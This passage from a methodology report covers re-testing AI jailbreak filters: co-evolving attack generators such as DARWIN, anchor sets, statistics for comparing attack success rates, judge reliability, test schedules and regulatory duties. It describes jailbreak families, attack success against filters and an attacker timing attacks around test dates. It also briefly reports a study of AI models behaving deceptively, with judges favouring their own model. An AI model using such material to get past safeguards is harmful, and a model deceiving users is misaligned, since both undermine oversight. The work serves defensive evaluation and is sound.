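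On nine public collections of harmful prompts, the final filter caught 95.0% on average, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for the best existing filter in the test, YuFeng-XGuard. A filter trained on a fixed set of attacks from the finished generator caught 89.6%. One trained on attacks generated during training from a fixed pool of 200 strategies caught 92.5%, so letting the generator and filter evolve together added the last 2.5 points.

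Public collections can make a filter look better than it is, as the earlier results for Qwen3Guard showed, so a test on unfamiliar attacks is more informative. Qi and colleagues kept some attack families out of the whole process and used 30 strategies from them to disguise 100 harmful requests. These attacks got past an early version of the filter 54% of the time and the final version 26% of the time. When the generator received no feedback from the filter, the final version let 38% through. Training on evolving attacks therefore helped against the held-out families. None of these attacks had been adapted to the filter, and adaptive ones would probably get through more often.

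Training on disguised harmless prompts kept the filter from blocking many more harmless requests. The final filter let through 80% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. When Qi and colleagues left the harmless training prompts undisguised, the figure fell to 59%, and when they removed them altogether, it fell to 25%. Detection of harmful prompts rose in both cases, probably because the filter had become more likely to flag any prompt.

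### Can a generator find a new principle?

Most of the evidence suggests that DARWIN finds new combinations of old attacks rather than inventing new ones. People supplied the starting strategies, and the outside sources contain ideas that other people had already published. The generator alters strategies with 15 preset types of change, such as a different social role, format or fictional setting. With 200 strategies, there are 200³, or eight million, possible chains of three, but these are combinations rather than distinct principles of attack. Checking that a strategy's text differs from earlier ones doesn't establish a new principle either, because two descriptions of the same trick can use quite different words.

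Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the generator's success rate fell from 78.2% to 52.0% when it had no access to outside sources, the largest drop from removing any one of four components. The rate fell to 56.5% when the generator could not combine and alter strategies. New ideas from people and recombination both contributed a lot, and a generator that only recombines can still be dangerous.

Jailbreak Distillation is more limited because it selects prompts only from those its attack programs produce. If none of the programs uses a certain principle, the suite will contain no examples of it.

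A fair test would remove one attack family from everything the generator can draw on, then check whether it still produces attacks from that family. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment would sort the generated attacks by how they work. The training data for the generator's language model may describe the missing family, so testers should choose a family discovered after that model's release. Qi and colleagues held out whole families to test the filter, not the generator.

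Until somebody runs such a test, it is safest to assume that current generators are good at producing variants of known attack families but unreliable at finding new ones. DARWIN writes its attacks with a small open model from 2023, and a generator built on a much stronger model might do better. For now, testers can leave most of the variants to software and use the time they save to look for new families in traffic, reports and expert red-teaming.

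### Keeping the suite in order

Each version of a test suite needs a number and a log of what changed and why, so that readers know which tests a score refers to. A tester might go from version 2.1 to 2.2 after adding variants to existing families, and to version 3.0 after adding a family or changing the judge. Each version should also keep an anchor set, a group of unchanged prompts, so that testers can compare scores across versions.

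A new family needs more than a few prompts. If a tester adds 30 and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. Conley and Chang recommend labelling results from small samples so that readers don't treat them as firm conclusions. The judge also needs checking on each new family, because a judge that marks ordinary answers correctly may fail on translated or encoded ones.

A suite can also keep some of its prompts secret. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, launched with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 confidential test prompts, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). Developers can practise on the public prompts, and a large gap between their scores on the two sets is a warning sign. But a company could in principle store any secret prompts that a tester runs on its servers, so testers need either an agreement that forbids this or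 a steady supply of replacements.

Retirement rules determine when a prompt stops counting towards the main score. It is reasonable to retire a prompt if it has leaked, if its request no longer counts as harmful, or if every tested system has blocked it for several versions in a row. Retired prompts can move to a separate regression set. The tester has to announce retirements because they can lower a filter's score even when the filter is no worse. If a filter blocks 980 of 1,000 attacks and the tester retires 600 that every tested system blocks, the filter now blocks 380 of 400, and its score falls from 98% to 95%.

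Testers should also avoid choosing prompts by their results on the system they want to score. A suite made up of one filter's past failures will make that filter look worse than its rivals. Jailbreak Distillation avoids this by using separate development models to choose prompts. Testers can use the same method to decide which prompts to retire.

The last decision is how much each family should count. If family i has an attack success rate sᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the overall rate is

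w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

The weights can follow real use or potential harm. The invented figures below show how much this matters.

| Family | Attack success rate | Weight by use | Weight by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of permission | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Encoded requests | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| Long multi-turn attacks | 40% | 1% | 80% |
| Overall rate | | 10% | 34% |

Weighting attack families by how often attackers use them reflects what a provider's staff will face on an ordinary day. But the weights come only from attacks that somebody noticed, and a rare attack may do the most damage. Weighting by harm emphasizes the worst outcomes, but experts may disagree about what those are. The simplest solution is to publish the rate for every family so that readers can apply their own weights. Conley and Chang recommend such a breakdown for every model release. In their tests, the most and least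 resistant models differed by at least 79 percentage points on each type of multi-turn attack.

### How MLCommons maintains its benchmark

MLCommons has changed its approach between versions of its jailbreak benchmark. Version 0.5 measured how much a model's safety score fell when testers put harmful requests inside known jailbreaks. MLCommons reported that each of 39 models scored lower under attack than without it. For text models, the baseline came from 1,200 prompts in a public dataset, according to MLCommons, so developers could have trained on them. The attack labels were also largely ad hoc, and users had trouble telling which kinds of attack a model could resist.

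MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7 in February. It sets out rules for building a benchmark but contains no test. Maple and colleagues postponed the full benchmark to version 1.0 because they hadn't yet measured how reliably the judge scored each kind of attack.

Under the February rules, most attacks enter the test suite through a systematic search of published work. The security group can admit a suddenly prominent attack more quickly if it agrees that the attack has had substantial coverage in reputable media, has spread quickly among practitioners, or has attracted interest from standards bodies. Maple and colleagues record these cases separately, so a reader can tell which attacks came from the search. This is a sensible way to respond quickly, although it favours attacks that get attention over those that do the most harm.

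Maple and colleagues also divide attacks into three tiers. Only the top tier counts towards published results, so the main test doesn't grow with every new paper. The other two tiers give researchers broader coverage. MLCommons plans to review the taxonomy periodically and invites outsiders to propose well-documented new techniques.

The rules exclude several kinds of attack that matter in practice, including attacks in other languages and multi-turn attacks, such as the splitting across sessions that Talos found. Every prompt must also belong to exactly one branch, so Maple and colleagues set aside prompts that combine several techniques when none clearly dominates. That makes the results easier to interpret, but combinations are among the most effective attacks known. Timm and colleagues found dozens of universal jailbreaks by mixing techniques, and DARWIN combines up to three at a time.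 Maple and colleagues list compound attacks as future work. Until the benchmark includes them, a good score will probably overstate how well a model resists current attackers.

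## Comparing scores when the test has changed

Refreshing a test suite keeps it relevant, but its new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If a filter missed 2% of attacks in March and 6% of a newer set in September, the filter may have got worse or the test may have got harder. Exam boards have the same problem with each year's new paper, so they repeat some old questions. In a test suite, the anchor set of unchanged prompts allows the same kind of comparison.

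### A worked example

Suppose a filter misses 20 of 1,000 attack prompts. The tester then replaces 300 of the prompts with ones from new attack families. The 700 prompts that remain from the original test are the anchor set. The table shows how many prompts the original filter and a retrained one miss.

| Filter and suite | Kept prompts | New prompts | Whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter, old suite | 14 of 700 (2%) | | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
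| Original filter, new suite | 14 of 700 (2%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 59 of 1,000 (5.9%) |
| Retrained filter, new suite | 21 of 700 (3%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

The original filter's miss rate nearly triples even though the filter is unchanged. Its result on the anchor set is the same as before, so the whole increase comes from the new prompts.

The provider could describe the retrained filter's 3.6% as worse than 2% or better than 5.9%. Either way, readers wouldn't learn that the filter is much better at stopping the new attacks but lets through 50% more of the old ones.

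The middle row is possible only if the provider has kept a working copy of the original filter. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links sets of questions in the same way, by having the same models answer all of them. Outside testers often have access only to the version currently on sale, so they depend on the anchor set.

A new suite can be much harder for one filter and only slightly harder for another, so subtracting the 3.9 points by which it was harder for the original filter may not correct other filters' scores. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found a similar problem in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. For seven models tested on both versions, a model that scored twice as high as another on the old version scored about 2.3 times as high on the new one. The uncertainty is wide,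 and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant shift would take about 31 models.

### Choosing the anchors

A tester has to recalculate the old score on the anchors alone, because retiring easy prompts makes an unchanged filter look worse.

Keeping only the attacks that succeeded last time makes a chatbot seem to have improved more than it has, because its answers vary from one try to the next. Suppose each of 1,000 attacks has a 5% chance of success. About 50 will succeed in the first test. If the tester repeats only those 50, two or three will succeed, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

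Some anchor prompts have to distinguish good systems from better ones, so *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only prompts for which at least one model in a reference group has a pass rate between 20% and 80%. Anchors can also become unreliable. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) removes questions with unstable difficulty estimates before linking two periods. In a jailbreak suite, the tester should also remove leaked anchors and recalculate the scores for both dates.

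### When two attack success rates are comparable

An anchor set keeps the prompts the same, but the rest of the test can still change. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. The paper likens a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

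In one study, one attack succeeded on 89% of requests and another, GCG, on 31%. The researchers collected 392 answers per request for the first attack and counted a success if the answer they selected as most harmful was judged harmful. They collected only one answer per request for GCG. If each answer independently had just a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers would have a 98% chance of including at least one harmful one. The two success rates therefore show little about which attack is better.

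The same error can occur if a re-test allows more tries than the earlier test. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Under StrongREJECT's criteria, none succeeded with one try each, but half succeeded at least once with 100 tries each. A tester who allows retries should therefore also run the requests without the jailbreak, using the same number of tries, to find out how much the jailbreak adds.

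Two attacks can have the same number of tries but different budgets. An automated attack may use other models to write prompts, or run several searches at once. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites requests with one that puts them inside a story. The rewriting attack scored 64% with five searches and up to 25 answers, while the story attack scored 32% with one answer. When they cut the rewriting attack to one search and allowed both attacks up to five answers, the story attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. For human red-teamers, the budget includes hours, skill and access to the filter's scores.

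The score also depends on how many variants of an attack are tested. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends looking at the success rate of the best variant, the average across all variants, and the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeds. If three variants each succeed on a different 10% of requests, the first two figures are 10% and the third is 30%. A re-test that switches from one of these figures to another can therefore show a change even if the system is the same.

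Sampling settings control how randomly a chatbot chooses its words. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied these settings on Llama 2, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the output is most random, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under test. It is better to use the settings that customers get and average the results of several tries. That average is still a one-try success rate and shouldn't be confused with the chance that at least one try succeeds.

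The false positive rate also has to stay the same, or at least be reported next to the miss rate, because a provider can lower one by moving the filter's threshold, which raises the other. The fairest comparison sets both filters to block the same share of a fixed set of harmless prompts, and this set also needs anchors.

### Changes of judge

Counting the attacks that a filter blocks requires no judgement of answers. Measuring how often the whole system gives a harmful answer does, and a different judge can change that rate without any change in the system. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the judge will on average report

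tα + f(1 − α),

where t is the share of harmful answers that it recognises and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful.

The judge's false alarm rate, f, matters most when true success rates are low. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful and the judge recognises 95% of them. If it also wrongly marks 1% of the harmless answers as harmful, the measured success rate will be 2.9%. If a new judge wrongly marks 3%, the measured rate will rise to 4.8%. Retries increase the error. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false alarm rate would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, even if every answer was harmless. This assumes the judge's errors are independent.

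A comparison can be unfair even with the same judge, because the judge's error rates may differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

Real judges differ by much more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A classifier built for the task recognised 97% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models recognised between 6% and 65%. Adding one refusal sentence before a harmful answer changed these chat models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. If an update makes a chatbot add refusals to answers that are otherwise just as harmful, its score from such a judge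 could improve. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges become less reliable when the attack or the model changes, and re-testing an updated chatbot with new attack families changes both.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested three models for deception, using 120 conversations per model with a simulated user. Each of the three models then judged all the conversations. The table shows the share of conversations that each judge considered free of deception.

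| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

In one study of deception, GPT-5.5 ranked first under one judge and last under another, on the same conversations. Two of the judges ranked their own model first. Similar totals can also hide disagreement. The GPT-5.5 and Claude judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly the same score but disagreed on 26 of its 120 conversations. Judges may agree more often about jailbreaks, because what counts as deception is easier to dispute than what counts as, say, instructions for making a weapon.

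Other choices had effects of similar size. Replacing the simulated user raised GPT-5.5's score from 82% to over 90%, as did asking the judge for stronger evidence before marking a conversation as deceptive. Repeating the conversations without changes gave scores between 82% and 87%. Fogliato and colleagues treat this range as the noise floor, so they would not read much into a change of three or four points after an update.

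Testers can handle a change of judge by saving the old answers and having the new judge score them too. If the judge is a commercial model, its provider may update it without asking, so testers also need a fixed set of human-labelled answers to check the judge against on each test date. The set should include answers to each new attack family and from each new chatbot version.

People who write new prompts can also introduce errors. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics from an earlier study and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. If a refreshed suite contains many such prompts, a chatbot that correctly answers them will look less safe.

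### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even if everything else stays the same, two scores will differ by chance. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't real and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. To tell miss rates p₁ and p₂ apart with separate sets of prompts, each filter version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For miss rates of 2% and 4%, the result is about 1,140 prompts per version. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation automatically.

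| Miss rates to tell apart | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 140 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts. In the worked example, 300 new prompts are plenty to show that the retrained filter is better at stopping new attacks, but 700 anchors would be far too few to separate 2% from 3% if each filter were tested on a different set. Comparing false positive rates takes even larger samples because the rates are so low. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless prompts per version, though these are much easier to collect than attacks.

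### Why similar prompts count for less

The formula assumes that each prompt provides independent evidence. Rewordings of one attack don't, because a filter that recognises one will probably recognise most of the others. If a suite has n prompts in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation r, the suite is worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent prompts. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, 1,140 prompts are worth about 240.

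Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error, a measure of expected chance error, about three times as large on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The effect can be even larger for jailbreaks. In the earlier example, a filter misses 2% of 1,000 attacks, and all the misses are in one of ten equal families. Treating the prompts as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, while Miller's formula for grouped questions gives 1.9 points. The smaller figure is fine for predicting results on more prompts from the same ten families, but the larger one is more appropriate for attacks in general, though still rough with only ten families.

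Adding new jailbreak families usually helps more than adding variants of existing jailbreaks. When a suite has fewer than a few hundred prompts, the usual error bars may still be too narrow. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave accurate ranges at every sample size.

### Testing both versions on the same prompts

Running both filters on the same prompts removes much of the noise, because a prompt that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. What matters is the share of prompts on which the filters disagree. If that share is d and the difference between their miss rates is δ, the formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses for paired tests is equivalent to

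n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

If two filters disagree on 3% of prompts, telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes about 580 prompts when both filters are tested on the same ones, compared with two separate sets of 1,140. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that this pairing typically cut the required sample size by a factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking the sample size from a standard calculator for separate samples and scaling it down for correlation. This gives about half the correct number with three of the five tools and formulas Kotawala checked.

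Pairing can also help show whether the retrained filter in the worked example has got worse at stopping old attacks. Suppose it misses eight anchors that the original filter caught, and catches one that the original missed. If the filters were equally good at stopping such attacks, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. If instead the two filters miss completely different anchors, 21 are newly missed and 14 newly caught, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 31% of the time. In both cases the original filter misses 14 anchors and the retrained one misses 21, so readers can't tell the cases apart unless the tester also publishes how many results changed.

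Similar prompts remain a problem even with pairing. If all eight newly missed anchors are versions of one trick, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases. It also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. A jailbreak tester could do this simply by testing the original system twice. If the two runs differ by two points, a two-point change after an update is weak evidence that the update had an effect.

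### The smallest useful re-test report

Comparing scores from two dates requires counts as well as percentages, and results for both versions on the same prompts. The table continues the worked example with invented figures for harmless prompts and harmful answers.

| | Original filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Version and threshold | 3, at 0.50 | 4, at 0.62 |
| Date of first test | 1 March | 1 September |
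| Anchor attacks missed | 14 of 700 | 21 of 700 |
| New attacks missed | 45 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Anchors with a changed result | | 8 newly missed, 1 newly caught |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 50 of 10,000 | 52 of 10,000 |
| Harmful answers obtained | 12 of 1,000 | 7 of 1,000 |

A short note should give the conditions that apply to both columns:

- the versions of the chatbot and the suite, and the sampling settings
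- the number of tries per prompt, and whether the attacks were adapted to either filter
- the judge's version, and its error rates on human-labelled answers from each system
- the number of attack families, with the results for each

If the chatbot has also changed, the tester should add a column for the original filter with the new chatbot, to separate the effects of the two changes. For tests by human red-teamers, the note should also give the number of people, the hours they spent and the access they had.

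The tester should keep every prompt, answer and verdict, even if the prompts have to stay secret. When the judge or the suite changes again, the tester can use these records to rescore the old results.

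## How often to re-test

Providers can re-test a filter on fixed dates, after any event that could change the result, or continuously on live traffic. Each approach fails in a different situation, so most providers need a combination of all three.

### Three schedules

A calendar schedule sets test dates in advance, such as the first Monday of every month. Its main advantage is that tests happen even when nobody suspects a problem. Slow drift never prompts anyone to call for a test, and a busy manager can always put off a test that has no date. Regular tests also show how fast the miss rate is rising, which a provider needs to know to choose a sensible interval.

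A provider that re-tests on a fixed schedule may not know for months whether its filter stops a new jailbreak. AISI published its automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks on 17 February 2026. A provider that tested only on 1 January and 1 July would have waited 134 days to find out whether its filter could stop the technique.

A trigger schedule starts a test when certain events occur, usually an update to the chatbot, a new tool or language, the publication of a new attack family, or an incident in which somebody got past the protections. This focuses testing on the times when old results are most likely to be wrong. If the provider controls the event, as with a model update, it can test before making the change and catch faults before they reach users. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list safety regression tests among the defences against fine-tuning and model updates that weaken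 safety behaviour.

Re-testing triggered by events works only if somebody notices the event. It misses both drift and any jailbreak an attacker keeps secret. Somebody also has to decide which changes are big enough to test. Ten small edits to a system prompt may each seem too minor, even though making all ten at once would clearly call for a re-test.

On a continuous schedule, staff and software monitor the filter's scores, label samples of traffic and read users' reports every day. This is the only schedule that covers what people actually send, including unpublished attacks. It can also catch large changes quickly, as Leong's simulations showed.

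Missed attacks are hard to find by labeling a sample of live traffic because they are rare. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks and the filter lets through ten of them. If analysts label 10,000 randomly chosen requests that the filter allowed, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. They can improve their chances by choosing requests that scored just below the threshold, but that won't help against an attacker whose prompts score as harmless. Live traffic also can't show whether the filter would stop an attack that nobody has tried on it yet.

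### How long a filter can drift

For gradual drift, a provider can calculate the longest safe interval from the current miss rate, the speed at which it rises and the highest rate the provider will accept. If the miss rate starts at m₀ and rises by r each month, it reaches the limit L after

T = (L − m₀) / r

months. In the 2023 data that Piet and colleagues assembled, an unchanged filter's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, or about 0.59 percentage points a month. With a limit of 2%, T is 1.8 / 0.59, or about three months.

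Testing and repair both have to fit into that time. Suppose a repair takes three weeks, about as long as Anthropic needed for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier. A provider that retrains its filter after every test can then leave at most about ten weeks between tests.

A provider that repairs the filter only when necessary has to act well before the limit, because the miss rate keeps rising until the next test and during the repair. It should start a repair as soon as a test shows a miss rate above

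A = L − r(I + R),

where I is the interval between tests and R is the repair time, both in months. With monthly tests and three-week repairs, A is about 1%. The second monthly test would show about 1.4%, and the provider would finish the repair with the rate at about 1.8%. If it waited for a test to show more than 2%, it would start after the fourth test and finish with the rate near 3%.

The three-month figure assumes the miss rate rises by the same amount each month. If it grew by the same percentage each month, it would take about six months to reach 2%. If most of the rise came early, it could pass 2% in little more than a month. The rate of increase also comes from one small filter and attacks from 2023, so a provider should replace it with its own figure once it has a few test results.

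The calculation also assumes that the test can measure drift. A fixed suite can't, so the provider has to collect and label many recent attacks. Even with 1,000 recent attacks and a true miss rate of 1.4%, the filter has about a one in five chance of missing ten or fewer. The provider would then measure a rate of 1% or less and wait another month, and the true miss rate would be about 2.4% by the time the repair was finished.

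### How long a new attack goes unseen

Sudden attacks need a different calculation because they have no slow rise to measure. If an attack appears at a random moment between two tests, the average wait until the next test is half the interval, which is three months on a six-month schedule and three and a half days on a weekly one. The attack also keeps working while the provider repairs the filter, so the table adds three weeks for the repair.

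| Time between tests | Average wait for a test | Longest wait | Average exposure, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 91 days | 182 days | 112 days |
| Three months | 46 days | 91 days | 67 days |
| One month | 15 days | 30 days | 36 days |
| One week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 24.5 days |
| One day | 0.5 days | 1 day | 21.5 days |

Testing weekly instead of every six months cuts the average exposure by more than three quarters. Testing daily shortens it by only three more days, because most of the remaining exposure is repair time. At that point, the provider would gain more by speeding up repairs. If it could repair the filter in a day, daily tests would become worthwhile, since they would cut the average exposure from 4.5 days to 1.5.

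Multiplying the average wait by the rate at which new attacks appear gives the average number of undiscovered attacks in circulation at once. Sangfor counted one new threat about every four days, which is probably a higher rate than most providers face. At that rate, a six-month schedule would leave about 23 undiscovered threats in circulation, and a weekly schedule would leave about one.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the first test after an attack appears will detect it. Suppose instead that each test has a chance p of detecting the attack, independently of the others. The provider waits half an interval for the first test and then, on average, 1/p − 1 further intervals, so the average wait is

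I(1/p − 1/2).

A weekly test with a 10% chance per run of detecting an attack takes about 67 days on average to detect it. A six-monthly test with a 90% chance takes about 111 days. A weak test can therefore detect an attack sooner than a strong one if the provider runs it often enough, but only if each run's chance of success is independent of earlier runs.

A fixed suite that contains nothing like the new attack has no chance of detecting it, however often the provider runs the suite. The three and a half days in the table therefore apply only to attacks the suite can detect, which are mostly old attacks that have started working again. An automated search for new jailbreaks gets a new chance with each run, although it tends to overlook the same kinds of attack each time.

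This also assumes that the attack appears at a random time. An attacker who knows the test dates can wait until the day after a test and have the full interval before the next one, so providers have good reason to keep the dates private. New products attract attackers, so a provider should expect more attempts in the first few weeks after a launch and test more often then.

Finally, the calculation leaves out other ways of learning about an attack. If researchers publish an attack and the provider tests its filter against it two days later, the provider doesn't have to wait for the next scheduled test, so the long waits apply to attacks that nobody reports.

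### Why cheap tests and expert tests need different intervals

A team can run stored prompts automatically every week, because each run takes little effort and nobody has to look at the results unless they change. Expert red-teaming is harder to split into short weekly sessions, because finding a new jailbreak can take days of uninterrupted work.

Suppose a provider budgets 1,000 hours of expert work a year. Spread evenly, that is about 19 hours a week. The four complete jailbreaks of Anthropic's first-generation classifiers took an average of 27 hours each to find, so many weekly sessions would end before a similar attack was ready. Under the rule of three, 19 hours without a success can't rule out a rate of one success every seven hours. Two 500-hour campaigns would give the provider much more information, because a campaign with no successes would rule out any rate above six per 1,000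 hours, if the rate is constant.

The argument for longer, less frequent tests is weaker for a large company with its own red-teamers, because a permanent team doesn't start from nothing each week. But the team still has to divide its time between products, and it will do better by spending a few weeks at a time on each than an hour a day on each.

Testing too often can also make expert tests worse. Anthropic's first safety policy required tests of its models' dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because the teams were still improving their methods, and that the extra time produced better tests. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Those tests measured what the models could do, not how well their filters worked, but rushing is just as harmful in red-teaming, because a hurried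 team finds fewer jailbreaks and so makes the filter look stronger.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, divides capability tests in a similar way. Every covered model goes through automated tests before release, and OpenAI adds "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, when its safety advisers want more evidence. OpenAI does this partly because it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up. The same reasoning applies to filters, which providers can change even more often than models.

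More frequent testing produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of reporting a decline that isn't real, a weekly test will produce two or three false alarms a year. If the provider checks ten attack families separately, it will get about 26. Staff who investigate a false alarm every other week will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Repeating a suspicious test on fresh prompts before acting reduces the risk from 5% to 0.25%, provided the two samples are independent. When outsiders run the tests, each run also gives the provider another chance to record their secret prompts.

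Weekly tests and expert testing work best together. When experts find a jailbreak, the provider can add it to the weekly suite to check whether the fix lasts. If the weekly score for one family of jailbreaks drops, the experts can examine that family next.

### A combined schedule

The schedule below is a starting point for a provider whose chatbot could help someone cause serious harm. The intervals follow from the calculations above, and the provider should adjust them based on its own results.

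| When | What the provider does | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Follows the filter's scores, labels samples of traffic, reads reports from users and bounty hunters | Attacks in widespread use, and blocked harmless requests |
| Every week | Runs the full suite automatically against the live system | Old attacks that work again |
| Every month | Tests recently collected attacks and runs an automated search for new ones | Drift |
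| Before any change to the chatbot, filter, tools or languages | Runs the suite on the new version, checks the thresholds and adds attacks that use the new feature | Faults that the change would introduce |
| Within days of an incident or a newly published attack family | Reproduces the attack and tries variants | Sudden attacks that somebody has reported |
| Every six months and before a major launch | Gives experts several hundred hours with the system | Attacks that nobody has reported |

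The weekly run should follow the same route as a customer's request, so that it also covers faults outside the filter. The monthly test measures drift, so it needs newly collected attacks and people to label them. That makes it the most expensive routine test and the easiest to neglect.

When a chatbot gains a new feature, the provider has to add tests to the old suite. If the chatbot can now read web pages, the provider has to test the chatbot against instructions planted in those pages. If it starts serving customers in a new language, the provider needs both attacks and harmless requests in that language, and has to check that the judge can grade the answers.

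A skilled attacker who finds a new jailbreak, tells nobody and uses it rarely may still escape every check except the expert test. Even if the experts always found such attacks, it would take three months on average. A company that worries about biological weapons may therefore want experts testing all year. A shop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries could reasonably do without experts and rely on the weekly run and re-tests triggered by its own updates.

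Providers should be quicker to shorten the interval between tests than to lengthen it. If the monthly tests show the miss rate rising twice as fast as expected, it will reach the limit in half the time. A run of good results is weaker evidence for testing less often, because an outdated test suite also produces them.

### What laws and official guidance require

Official texts set few fixed intervals for re-testing, and they often combine two duties: re-testing protections, to find out whether attackers can get past them, and re-testing capabilities, to find out how much harm the model could do if they did. OpenAI runs capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so these tests can be up to date and very thorough without revealing anything about the filter.

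The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to help show that they comply. The EU's AI Office can enforce the Act's rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

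Companies that sign the Code promise protections robust enough against jailbreaking. After launch, they have to keep monitoring their models, for example by running bug bounties or watching public forums. They also have to run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves, such as a date, an increase in computing power, a new tool or wider access for users.

The closest thing to a re-testing deadline is the requirement that a company send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The report must be based on a full risk assessment, but the company can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still hold. The company is exempt if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't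 changed since the last report.

That last exemption leaves a gap for filters. If a chatbot stays the same for a year while attackers learn to beat its filter, the six-month rule doesn't apply, but other duties do. The company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened. It must also reassess its whole safety framework if its protections have become, or are likely to become, much less effective. Both duties depend on somebody noticing the decline, as triggers usually do. Even if nobody does, the company must still assess the framework every 12 months.

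The Code is stricter about changes a company makes on purpose. If a change to a model undermines the earlier safety case, the company has to finish the new assessment and update its report before releasing the change. This is the right order for filters too, since the company can fix a fault found before release before it harms anyone.

Samwald and colleagues also set a time limit that affects repairs. Companies have to give some independent testers free access to their models, and normally can't delay publication of the testers' findings for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. They can delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would greatly increase the danger, and a working universal jailbreak might well qualify. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are shorter, from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm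 to someone's health, but they cover reports to the authorities, not new tests of the filter.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a "material modification," they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification."

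SB 53 also requires transparency reports, which include assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The bill tracker LegiPlex describes the reports as due before a developer releases a new or modified system. Developers therefore have to assess risk at release, while the yearly review covers the framework. A company could complete that review without trying any new jailbreaks, unless its framework promises such tests. Because the law requires large developers to implement their frameworks, a promise to re-test filters would be more binding in a framework than in a blog post.

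Guidance from public bodies is voluntary. The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on misuse risk. In its principles for evaluating safeguards, the AI Security Institute asks developers to plan regular reassessments.

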